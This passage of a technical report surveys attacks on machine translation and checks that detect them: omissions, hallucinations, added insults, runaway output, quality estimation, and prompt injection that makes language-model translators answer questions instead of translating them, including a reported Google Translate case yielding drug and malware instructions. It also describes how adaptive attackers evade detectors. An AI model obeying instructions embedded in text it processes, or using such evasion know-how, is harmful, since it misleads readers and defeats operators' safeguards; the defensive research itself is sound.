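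Linguists then checked the exact words the method highlighted. The words were missing from the translation in 36% of the English–German cases and 14% of the Chinese–English ones. Some of these were omissions that all three original raters had overlooked.

These were accidental omissions, often of a few words. A whole missing sentence should be easier to find, but the test excluded texts with more than one sentence. A defender would also have to extend the list of phrases to cover short words that change the meaning. Vamvas and Sennrich's version would never delete the English "not" on its own, because the standard grammatical scheme classes it as a particle and they did not select particles.

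The choice of scoring model matters even more. The hidden-sentence attack searches for a joining word that makes the shortened translation probable given the full source, and this probability is the first of the two quantities that contrastive conditioning compares. If the attack raises the probability of the end marker from 0.02 to 0.95, the translation scores −0.341 with the full source, slightly above its score of −0.344 without the second sentence, so the method does not detect the omission. Vamvas and Sennrich used mBART50 for scoring, one of the models Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked. A defender should use a scoring model that the attacker is unlikely to have targeted, although an attack developed on one model may also work on another.

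### Content with no basis in the source

Contrastive conditioning can also look for added words if the defender swaps the two languages and uses a backward model to calculate whether deleting part of the translation makes the source more probable. This worked badly, as only 4% of the English–German sentences and 2% of the Chinese–English sentences flagged for additions contained one. Additions were rare in the data, and differences in sentence structure between the languages caused many of the false alarms.

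If much of the translation is unrelated to the source, comparing whole sentences works better. A cross-lingual model converts the source and the translation into vectors u and v, and the detector calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The value is 1 if both vectors point in the same direction and is usually low for unrelated sentences. Dale and colleagues tested two such models, LaBSE and LASER, on the collection of accidental German–English hallucinations. They also tried an entailment model called XNLI, which estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another. The score is

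P(translation follows from source) × P(source follows from translation)

The table gives the AUROC, then the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations at a threshold that catches 90% of all hallucinations. Fully detached translations contain nothing from the source. COMET-QE is a quality estimation model.

| Check | All hallucinations | Fully detached translations |
|---|---:|---:|
| LaBSE | 0.917 / 26% | 0.985 / 70% |
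| Entailment in both directions | 0.909 / 24% | 0.987 / 60% |
| LASER | 0.794 / 14% | 0.912 / 21% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 / 14% | 0.661 / 6% |

Dale and colleagues attribute the gap between LaBSE and LASER to how the two models were trained. Only LaBSE was trained to rank correct translations above wrong ones. LASER is also the filter that let nearly all the poisoned sentence pairs through in the Malay–Javanese experiments.

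LaBSE and LASER are not much help in detecting small changes. Both failed to detect most errors less severe than hallucination, and a wrong name in an otherwise faithful sentence is one such error.

Entailment has an advantage with omissions. If a translation drops the flood warning, the translation still follows from the source, but the source no longer follows from the translation. If the probabilities for these two directions are 0.95 and 0.05, their product is only about 0.05. The entailment model flagged a large share of the incomplete translations in the collection, and LaBSE flagged some of them. A defender could also look at the two probabilities separately, since a low probability that the source follows from the translation suggests an omission, and a low probability in the other direction suggests an addition.

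### Insults, threats and changes of tone

Sometimes the defender knows what kind of harm to expect and can check for it directly. A check for added toxicity, for example, looks for insults, slurs or threats that appear in the translation but not in the source. The simplest version uses a list of offensive words for each language, and a classifier can take context into account. The backdoor that replaced a surname with an insult should be easy to catch this way, because a faithful translation would not contain the insult.

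Comparing the translation with the source prevents many false alarms, since a correct translation of an abusive message is also abusive. But word lists also contain words that are harmless in a recipe or a medical text, and a list for a small language may be short or out of date. A platform that moderates hate speech should also check for threats in the source that are missing from the translation its moderators read.

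The 2017 mistranslation would have passed a check for swear words because "attack them" contains none. A threat classifier could have flagged the Hebrew, but to show that the translation had added the threat, the defender would also have needed an Arabic classifier that correctly labeled the greeting as harmless.

A similar check compares the sentiment of the source and the translation. Raina and Gales's attack has to shift a classifier's verdict on the translation while leaving the verdict on the source unchanged, so a successful attack produces a gap between the two. In the German football report, the English translation scored 61% positive after the attack. If a German classifier had given the source about 10%, the gap would have been around 50 percentage points.

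Ordinary translations have gaps too, since classifiers for different languages rarely agree exactly. A defender should measure the usual gap on clean translations with the same language pair and text type, and flag only larger gaps. Short texts and irony will still cause errors. Nobody appears to have published a test of toxicity or sentiment comparison against these attacks, and neither check can detect a changed date or dose.

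### Translations that do not end

The length ratio is much more useful against attacks that waste computing time. An attacker who can delay the end marker makes each request take more computation, because the system may keep producing tokens until it reaches a fixed limit. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three open translation systems. Changing a single character or token per sentence raised the response time by 85% to 3,153%.

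In one German–English example, one extra letter increased the response time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. If time grows in proportion to length, this is roughly the increase that would occur if a 22-token translation ran on to the model's 512-token limit. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments to nine models, some for other tasks, and found average increases of 325% to 3,244%.

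Existing limits offered little protection. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a length limit in the settings of 1,400 public translation models. Almost 98% of these limits were between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than most sentences need, and none of the models had a time limit. They reject a small fixed limit as impractical because translations vary so much in length, and propose a detector that checks each input before translation.

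Limiting the output length based on the source length avoids part of the problem. Suppose the operator stops the system at 20 tokens more than twice the source length. A 22-token source then allows at most 64 output tokens, and the attack increases computation about threefold instead of 23-fold. An attacker who stays just below the limit goes undetected but can do little damage. The operator has to set the limit separately for each language pair, since some languages need many more tokens than others for the same content.

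A translation can cross the limit without an attack, because language models sometimes add explanations or alternatives that nobody asked for. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists such verbosity among the new problems for evaluation systems.

### Quality estimation as a detector

A defender who does not know what kind of error to expect can use quality estimation. CometKiwi, a typical example, combines a multilingual encoder with a component that turns the encoder's output into a score. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings of translations paired with their sources, most of them collected for WMT between 2017 and 2019. More recent estimators often start from a language model. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 to build MetricX-25.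 A defender can also ask a general-purpose language model for a rating without training it further. In each case, the detector flags translations that score below a threshold.

In *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, Garland and Berger (2026) measured how well such scores separate translations with at least one error from error-free ones. They used WMT data from 2023 and chose the first, a middle and the last system in the official ranking for each translation direction. The table gives the AUROC. The second estimator is MetricX-23 for Chinese–English and, for English–German, GEMBA-MQM, which uses a language model as a judge.

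| Translation system | CometKiwi | Second estimator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chinese–English, ranked first | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Chinese–English, middle | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Chinese–English, ranked last | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| English–German, ranked first | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| English–German, middle | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| English–German, ranked last | 0.81 | 0.83 |

If the scores of faulty and error-free translations follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.66 means detecting about 24% of faulty translations while wrongly flagging 10% of error-free ones. An AUROC of 0.81 means detecting about 48% at the same false-alarm rate. The results were much the same when Garland and Berger ignored minor errors.

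Both estimators did worst on the best translation system in each direction, probably because its remaining errors are subtler. Estimators have improved since 2023, but so have translation systems.

Lavie and colleagues report that in the 2025 WMT competition, large language models were the best at ranking whole translation systems but did poorly on individual segments, which are what a detector has to judge. Three older measures did best on segments, but they compare the translation with a human reference, which a live detector doesn't have. Lavie and colleagues call the success of these measures surprising and say it needs further analysis. Evaluation systems also struggled to locate errors and judge their severity, and results varied widely between languages. The test was harder than everyday traffic, because the organisers selected difficult source texts and had people rate only those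 that the translation systems translated most differently.

In 2026, WMT added a task that is closer to detection. Participants have to decide for each segment whether the translation is free of errors. Such data are usually unbalanced, so the organisers score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FN are the numbers of faulty translations that the detector flags and misses, and FP and TN are the numbers of error-free translations that it flags and passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are faulty. A detector that passes everything is right 95% of the time, but its MCC counts as 0. A detector that flags 30 of the faulty translations and 95 error-free ones is right 88.5% of the time, but its MCC is 0.33.

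One entry, *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), uses the language model GPT-5.4 to give each segment a single score, without reasons or a list of errors. Its developers had no rated translations into Northern Sámi and did not speak the language, so they planted random errors in 1,000 segments and used another 1,000 as clean examples. Defenders will face the same shortage of test data in many small languages. But they may not need a very large model. The findings of the 2026 competition, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

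### Hard texts and small errors

An estimator can detect an attack that works by lowering its score, but naturally difficult texts also score low. Zogaj and colleagues' rewriting model lowered the average CometKiwi score on the WMT25 texts by 0.15, but the unaltered WMT25 texts already scored 0.11 lower than the unaltered WMT24 texts. A threshold set on one year's texts could therefore flag much of the next year's even without an attack.

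A single wrong word may hardly lower the score, partly because of the ratings that estimators learn to predict. In one of the rating schemes used at WMT, a translation generally loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A translation with a wrong dose and no other errors therefore loses five points, while one with six clumsy phrases loses six. Even an estimator that predicted these ratings perfectly would rank the dangerous translation above the clumsy one.

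Dale and colleagues note that quality estimators' training data also contain few very bad translations, and that COMET-QE's scores did not separate hallucinations from lesser errors. Specially built test sets at WMT25 showed that current evaluation systems can give too much credit to fluent text with irrelevant content. Of the weaknesses these tests found, this is the most useful to an attacker, who wants a translation that reads well and is wrong. The systems were also unstable on poor translations, showed a systematic gender bias, and agreed poorly with human judgments on languages with little training data.

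A defender can also check names, numbers and negations directly, without relying on a general score. A program can extract the figures from both texts and report, for example, that 15 mg has become 50 mg. It has to allow for "half past three" becoming "15:30" and for 1,500 being written as 1.500 in German. Names need a similar comparison that allows for different alphabets and spellings. Negation is harder to check because it often moves into another word, as when "not possible" becomes "impossible". The broader task of finding errors that change the meaning is usually called *critical error detection*. *How Small Can You Go?* compares language models with fewer than two billion parameters on this task for English–German, with the aim of running them on a user's own device.

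Attackers may also try to fool the estimator. The rewriting model lowered Sentinel's score without making the texts harder to translate, which shows that a language model can learn to exploit such a score. An attacker wants the opposite, a bad translation with a good score, and can change only the source. This is easiest when the estimator and the translation system misunderstand the source in the same way, which may happen more often if both use the same underlying language model.

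WMT's 2026 competition invites people to look for such weaknesses. Participants called breakers submit examples that they expect evaluation systems to get wrong, and the developers of those systems must then score the examples. Breakers can choose the translation as well as the source, so a successful example does not prove that an attacker could make a real translation system produce that translation.

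### Which check suits which attack

In the table below, "measured" means researchers tested the check on that kind of error, though the errors were nearly always accidental. "Inferred" means the judgment follows from how the check works or from related results.

| Attack aim | Output length | Contrastive conditioning | Similarity or entailment | Toxicity or sentiment comparison | Quality estimation |
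|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Inferred: weak | Untested | Measured: similarity misses most lesser errors | Untested | Measured: AUROC 0.66 to 0.83 |
| One name, number or negation changed | Inferred: no use | Inferred: weak | Inferred: similarity weak; entailment untested | Inferred: no use unless the tone changes | Inferred: weak |
| Content omitted | Inferred: weak for short omissions | Measured: finds 19% or 62%, depending on the languages | Measured: entailment flags a large share | Inferred: helps only if the missing part affects the tone | Untested |
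| Translation unrelated to the source | Inferred: weak | Untested | Measured: AUROC up to 0.987 | Untested | Measured: AUROC 0.66 for COMET-QE |
| Insult or threat added | Inferred: no use | Measured for additions in general: at most 4% of flags correct | Inferred: weak | Inferred: strong | Untested |
| Tone changed | Inferred: no use | Inferred: helps only if words are missing | Inferred: weak | Inferred: strong | Untested |
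| Excessive output | Inferred: strong | Untested | Untested | Inferred: no use | Untested |

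## Source text that gives instructions to a language-model translator

A translator built on a general-purpose language model can follow instructions in the source text instead of translating them. If the source is a question, the reader may get an answer in fluent German and have no way of knowing that the original was a question.

### One stream of tokens

With I for the operator's instruction and X for the source, the model gives each possible output token the probability

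P(yₖ | I, X, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The formula does not mark the instruction I as a command or the source text X as material to translate. Both are tokens in one sequence, and the model must infer from their wording and position which ones to act on. Developers train general-purpose models to act on requests, and a request inside the source text can look much like one from the operator. In the training data of a dedicated translation model, the correct output for every text is a translation, even if the text is a command.

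Operators can put the source text inside quotation marks or tags to separate it from their instructions. But these markers are tokens too, so they work only as well as the model has learned to treat the text inside them as material to translate, and an attacker can imitate them.

A translator also cannot ignore every instruction apart from the request to translate. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that this year's test texts would come with additional instructions on how to translate them. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) lists the four official categories: formal or informal voice, glossaries, structured translation, and style and expressions. A system that takes part fully has to follow a glossary but translate any command in the text itself rather than obey it.

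### Questions that came back as answers

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured how often language models answer a question they should translate. They used mBART50 to translate the 817 English questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, into German, French, Romanian and Russian. They chose mBART50 because it is built for translation and has no tendency to answer questions. After removing bad translations, they made an attacked version of each question by adding an instruction before it to answer it rather than translate it.

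BLEU was a poor way to score the results. For a question about which films Australia still bans for being offensive, a good translation scored 23, while an answer that there are no such films scored 39 because eight of its nine words also appear in the reference. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, as every reference did. The table gives the averages across models.

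| Direction | Clean questions | Attacked questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| German into English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English into German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French into English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English into French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

Models had more trouble with questions when translating from English than into it, even without an attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that models are more easily distracted by questions in the language they know best. The two directions do not cover quite the same models, since the older T5 and FLAN-T5 translated only from English. But the gap on clean questions was just as wide in the Russian tests (90.3% against 70.8%), which included neither of those models.

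The true gap may be even larger. Without an example translation in the prompt, Llama 2 often repeated the English question instead of translating it, and the question mark made this count as a success.

OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translated English questions, each preceded by an adversarial instruction, into German or French. Accuracy peaked at the middle model sizes and dropped sharply at larger ones. For a question about why veins look blue, InstructGPT models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters returned a German question, but the 175-billion-parameter model answered in German that the blood in veins is rich in oxygen. Two later models of the same size translated both the instruction and the question, as a translator should.

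The middle-sized models had left out the injected instruction. The question-mark test accepts this too, although part of the source is missing.

Larger Llama 2 models were also worse at translating attacked questions into English, but one example translation in the prompt prevented this. The chat version did worst at its middle size. The effect of size on whether a model followed instructions in the source text therefore depended on training and on the prompt, and these results are weak evidence of how a model from 2026 would behave.

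### The WMT test suite of 2024

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) extended the experiment to every language pair and system in that year's WMT competition. It tested the systems on clean questions and five attacks. One attack was the direct instruction from the earlier study. The other four imitated the format of a prompt, so that the question seemed to belong to a new task. Two of these used JSON, a common format for structured data, and two added an example of an answered question.

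They kept the question-mark test and added several others. One checked the language of the output. Another compared each output with a reference translation and a set of possible answers, and recorded which it resembled more. In a third, a small version of GPT-4o labelled each output as a translation, an answer or something else. For the attacks without an added example, the table gives the share of outputs it labelled as translations, followed by the share it labelled as answers.

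| Type of system | No attack | Direct instruction | Imitated prompt | Imitated prompt in JSON |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General-purpose language models | 92% / 6% | 48% / 46% | 44% / 39% | 67% / 13% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 93% / 6% | 65% / 26% | 52% / 31% | 76% / 10% |
| Commercial online services | 91% / 7% | 76% / 14% | 49% / 32% | 78% / 6% |
| Other and unknown designs | 62% / 6% | 40% / 22% | 18% / 30% | 25% / 13% |

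The types of system differ most clearly on the direct instruction. General-purpose models answered the questions almost as often as they translated them, and fine-tuning for translation removed much of the problem. The results in the bottom row are harder to interpret because those systems often failed on clean questions too.

The labels are noisy. On clean questions, practically every output of the online services ended with a question mark, yet the judge labelled 7% of them as answers. Under the imitated prompt, 92% ended with a question mark and the judge labelled 32% as answers. If both figures cover the same outputs, at least 24% were labelled as answers despite ending with a question mark, and on most of these one of the two tests must have been wrong. The 32% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the attack succeeded.

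For Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese, Miceli-Barone and Sun wrote the attacks both in the source language and in English. With the direct instruction, general-purpose models answered 23 percentage points less often when the attack was in English. In the earlier study, English was the language the system expected, so the two results may not conflict. For the online services, the share of outputs in the correct language was 30 to 65 points lower with English attacks in the four imitated formats, while the share of answers changed by at most 9 points. A service set to translate from Czech may have returned the English text unchanged.

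Systems that translated clean text better also tended to resist the attacks better, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation in resistance.

### Later tests and a case on Google Translate

Prompt injection then seems to have dropped out of the competition. *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (Haddow, Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) lists together six test-suite papers, which cover gender, legal texts, informal writing from Reddit, two kinds of terminology and a range of linguistic difficulties, but not injection. For 2026, WMT lets test-suite providers write a separate prompt for each source text, so they could test different ways of marking off the source. This year's test-suite papers are due with the conference at the end of October.

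Google switched Google Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that users could then make the service answer a question by adding an instruction to the text. One user got it to produce instructions for making drugs and malware. Android Authority reported in February 2026 that the behaviour appeared only in certain language combinations, that Google had not commented, and that users could avoid it by switching to Classic mode.

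Neither report measures how often the attack worked, but the case shows how quickly a robustness result can become outdated. In 2024, online services were the hardest to divert with a direct instruction, but a provider can replace the model behind such a service without its customers changing anything.

### Looking for instructions in the source

A defender can run a classifier on the source text before translation to detect embedded instructions. A perplexity filter cannot replace the classifier, because an injected instruction can be as fluent as the rest of the text.

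Instruction classifiers have the opposite weakness of flagging ordinary text that resembles an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that some had learned to flag text based on single words, such as "ignore". Two well-known classifiers, ProtectAIv2 and Prompt-Guard, flagged a harmless sentence because it contained that word. The paper introduced NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attacks.

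*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject to test several newer safety classifiers. Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one word typical of injection attacks and 10.62% of those with three. The rate rose from 0% to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard and from 0.88% to 2.65% for WildGuard. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, raised no false alarms. The percentages imply only 113 prompts per group, so small differences mean little. NotInject also contains no attacks, so the results don't show how many attacks each classifier would catch.

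Text submitted for translation is probably harder for prompt-injection detectors than the NotInject benchmark, because harmless source text often contains instructions. A recipe consists almost entirely of commands. A manual may tell the owner to ignore a warning light for the first minute. A security handbook may quote a prompt injection to explain it, and its readers need the quotation translated.

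Sometimes the whole source text is addressed to a language model. For *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), researchers used a model to translate English prompts into Persian and Chinese. Some prompts asked for code or images, and the researchers told the model to translate these requests rather than execute them. An input classifier could have falsely flagged much of this material as adversarial.

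Asking whom an instruction addresses is more useful than asking whether a text contains one. Instructions in a manual are meant for the machine's owner, while an injection is meant for the translator. The wording often doesn't show who is being addressed, so the classifier has to use context. *CAPTURE* (2025) tries to provide that context by training separate classifiers for programming, films and stocks, with harmless examples that combine suspicious words with requests suited to each subject. An operator that translates only film reviews could copy this approach, but a general translation service receives text on every subject and would need far more examples.

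A classifier would need example instructions in every source language. One trained only on English instructions would have missed the Czech and Japanese ones, which diverted the general-purpose models in the WMT test more often than the English ones did.

### Translation or answer?

Output checks test whether the system translated the source text. They don't depend on how the attacker phrased the instruction, and they don't flag failed attempts. If the system translates an injected instruction as an instruction, the translation is correct, even if the instruction is hostile.

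Identifying the language of the output is the check that takes the least compute. It detects a system that copies the source text or answers it in the source language instead of translating it, but not one that answers in the target language.

A defender can check whether a question in the source is still a question in the translation. Looking for a question mark is a fast but crude way to do this. The test needs adjusting for each language, and Miceli-Barone and Sun allowed for Chinese question marks and closing quotation marks. In Armenian, one of the new target languages at WMT in 2026, the mark sits inside the questioned word, so a test that checks only the last character would always fail. The test also can't be used on sources that aren't questions.

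A language model can make the broader judgment of whether an output is a translation at all. *DiscoX* (2025), a benchmark for translating specialist texts, has a judge model check this first. The judge rejects outputs that stay in the source language and answer or summarise the text, and those that omit more than half of it. It accepts a mixed response if at least half is in the target language. This works for a benchmark, but a translation of a long document would easily pass even if the translator had obeyed an instruction in it, so a defender should apply the check to each sentence.

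The injected instruction can also affect the judge, because the judge's prompt contains the same source text. Word alignment and language identification are safer in this respect because neither follows instructions. Words that alignment leaves unlinked can reveal that the translator answered a question instead of translating it, but there are few such words when the answer repeats most of the question, as in the Australian film example.

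All the published translation tests described here asked the model to answer a question, and it is easy to recognise when a model has done this instead of translating. An attacker could instead ask for a translation that is slightly more flattering or leaves out one complaint. The output would be in the right language, its questions would still be questions, and most of it would align with the source. Detecting the change would require the checks for omissions and tone, which are weak against small changes.

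An answer in place of a translation does not prove that someone attacked the system. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) lists this among ordinary translation errors. In its example, the source asks how seven friends should split a bill of $84, and the faulty output says that each pays $12, although nobody had told the model to solve the problem.

Comparing the results from both ends helps separate these cases. The table assumes both checks work as intended, except for the false alarm on the manual.

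| Case | Instruction classifier | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual with many commands, translated correctly | May flag it | Pass |
| Injected instruction, translated as text | Flags it | Pass |
| Maths problem, solved instead of translated | Passes | Flag it |
| Injected instruction, obeyed | Flags it | Flag it |

The manual and the faithfully translated injection can produce the same pattern, so an operator that blocks everything the classifier flags would withhold two correct translations. Somebody has to read the source to decide whether the sender meant harm.

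## False alarms, thresholds and attackers who know the detector

People can check flagged sources only if there are few enough of them. Because most text sent for translation is clean, even a detector with good test results can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### When manipulation is rare

Suppose 100 of a million sentences are manipulated, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 manipulated sentences and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

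In general, if m is the share of manipulated texts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = m × d / [m × d + (1 − m) × f]

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 100 manipulated sentences, only 1.0% of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For about half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the share of manipulated texts.

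Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate must be.

Test data often hide the problem because they contain far too many attacks. On 500 clean and 500 manipulated sentences, the same detector would raise 450 true alarms and five false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Mixtures like this are common. One test set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, has 585 clean and 432 manipulated items, and another has twice as many manipulated items as clean ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture, as accuracy and F1 do, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no operator could use.

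*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calculates how the rarity of attacks affects the alarms of a prompt-injection detector with an F1 above 0.98. If there were one attack for every nine clean inputs, 89.3% of the alarms would be real, but that share would fall to 7.0% with one attack for every 999 clean inputs.

Reporting the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate is more informative. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, at which the best earlier detector caught 9.4% of prompt injections and the paper's own detector caught 65.3%. In a million texts containing 100 attacks, the new detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside about 65 true ones.

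### Setting a threshold from clean text

To set a threshold, a defender scores a sample of clean texts and chooses a value that only the permitted share of them score above. Confirming a very low false-alarm rate requires a very large sample. If none of n clean texts causes an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

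Published tests are often much smaller. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on 115 to 118 harmless English texts per category of harm. In three categories the service flagged none of them, but with so few texts the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%. *PVDetector* (2026) set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using 100 clean queries, so the threshold depended on the one or two highest-scoring queries. One false alarm in 100 queries is compatible with a true rate of 0.03% to 5.4%.

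The sample must also be free of manipulated texts. At a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, only three of 30,000 texts may exceed the threshold. If the defender draws the sample from traffic in which one text in 10,000 is manipulated, about three of the 30,000 will be attacks, and these could push the threshold too high.

A threshold that works on one collection may fail on another. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set a perplexity threshold at the highest value in a collection of unaltered harmful requests, so the filter flagged none of them. It flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from a different collection across five models. A sliding-window version flagged 8.9% on average and 16% with one of the models.

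Every extra check in a long document adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the sliding window for perplexity. If N independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for the whole document is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies this formula to a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real rate would be lower than 98%, but a defender still has to set the threshold using whole documents if that is what people submit.

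### Whose clean text gets flagged

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% can still flag some groups of writers far more often than others. If 5% of users write in a dialect, and the detector wrongly flags 12% of their texts and 0.42% of everyone else's, the overall rate is still 1%. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) makes this objection to software that looks for machine-written student essays.

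Perplexity differs between groups of writers. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the language model Gopher, found higher perplexity on tweets from a corpus associated with African American users than on tweets from one associated with white users. Perplexity on both fell at about the same rate as models grew, so the gap remained. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found a similar gap when models had to fill in missing phrases, with the largest differences for verb phrases. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six newer models preferred standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English, so giving a model more of the writer's own text may not remove the gap. *Classist Tools* (2024) found higher perplexity for speakers of lower social class in British and American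 shows.

Language learners' writing can be flagged for the opposite reason, because it is too predictable. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors of machine-written text on 91 essays written by people for an English examination. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them. These detectors flag text with *low* perplexity, and learners often use common words and standard constructions. A filter that looks for high perplexity would be more likely to pass such essays, but one that flags both unusually high and unusually low perplexity could bring the bias back.

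The language and script of a text can also affect false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, reports that a non-Latin script alone could raise the suspicion score, and that retraining only partly corrected this. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that translating users' requests from English into Amharic raised one mid-sized model's false-alarm rate by 5.0 percentage points. The strongest models' rates changed by about one point or less in every language tested.

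Comparisons of false alarm rates between languages are easy to misread. In *SITO*, the service flagged 4.3% of harmless texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those written in English, though the margins of error overlap. It flagged only 0.8% of English texts translated into Ukrainian, so the difference probably came from the texts rather than the language.

Perplexity also depends on the type of text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, clean financial texts had an average perplexity of 20.1, compared with 13.3 for clean texts from HotpotQA.

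### One threshold or several

A defender can set a separate threshold for each language, dialect or type of text. In the earlier example of overlapping scores, a log-perplexity threshold of 5.4 flagged 1% of clean texts. If dialect texts average 4.6 instead of 4.0, with the same spread, that threshold flags 9% of them. Raising the threshold for dialect texts to 6.0 reduces that to 1%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough clean text from every group, which is hardest to find for small languages and dialects. The system also has to recognise the group. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) found that common language-identification tools mistook tweets by African Americans for non-English more often than tweets by white people. A system that makes this mistake would apply the wrong threshold to the texts the separate one was meant to protect. An attacker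 could also imitate dialect, since a text with a log-perplexity of 5.8 would pass under the dialect's threshold.

Sometimes no threshold gives both good detection and few false alarms. Shire and Kim tested three detectors on harmless prompts about security-related subjects, taken from public collections. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on the normal test, the lowest average false-alarm rate for any detector was 22.6%. They also retrained the detectors on extra harmless examples. This reduced the false-alarm rate of one detector, DeBERTa, from 48% to 0.1% on specially written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rates would be lower on ordinary traffic.

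### Combining detectors

Several weak detectors can form a strong one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each have a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their results are independent for both clean and manipulated texts. The last column again assumes 100 manipulated sentences in a million.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
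|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector alone | 60% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least one of three | 93.6% | 14.3% | 0.07% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 0.73% | 0.9% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.0125% | 15% |

Requiring two of the three detectors to agree catches slightly more attacks than using one detector, and causes about a seventh as many false alarms.

Real detectors often make the same mistakes. If the seven detectors in the study of learners' essays had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged the same essay at most about 3% of the time (0.612⁷). They all wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 essays, or 20%. Agreement between detectors is weak evidence if they all respond to the same feature of the writing.

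An attacker can also evade several detectors with a single constraint. Keeping perplexity low weakens whole-text and sliding-window filters, and usually ONION's word-by-word score. Suppose this reduces each detection rate in the example from 60% to 6%. If the detectors remain independent, the two-of-three rule catches only 1% of attacks, barely above its false-alarm rate of 0.73%. Changing only one word similarly weakens checks of the translation, because it barely changes the scores for quality estimation, sentence similarity or round-trip translation.

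A better combination uses detectors that look for different things, such as perplexity for strange wording, contrastive conditioning for omissions and a direct comparison of numbers. Making the source more fluent does not hide a wrong dose from the number check. But each check covers only some attacks, so requiring two to agree could miss most of those that only one covers. Operators will often have to let any one check raise an alarm and accept the false alarms from all of them.

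### Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors

All the detection rates so far assume that the attacker does not react to the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs inputs to pass it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors of manipulated images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The attacker either did not know about the detector, knew everything about it, including its parameters, or knew how the defender had trained it but had no access to the finished detector.

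Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than people had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. With full knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten by searching for images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. One detector, a separate neural network, had recognised manipulated images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The adapted attack got past it every time, and the average change to the images was only about 10% larger.

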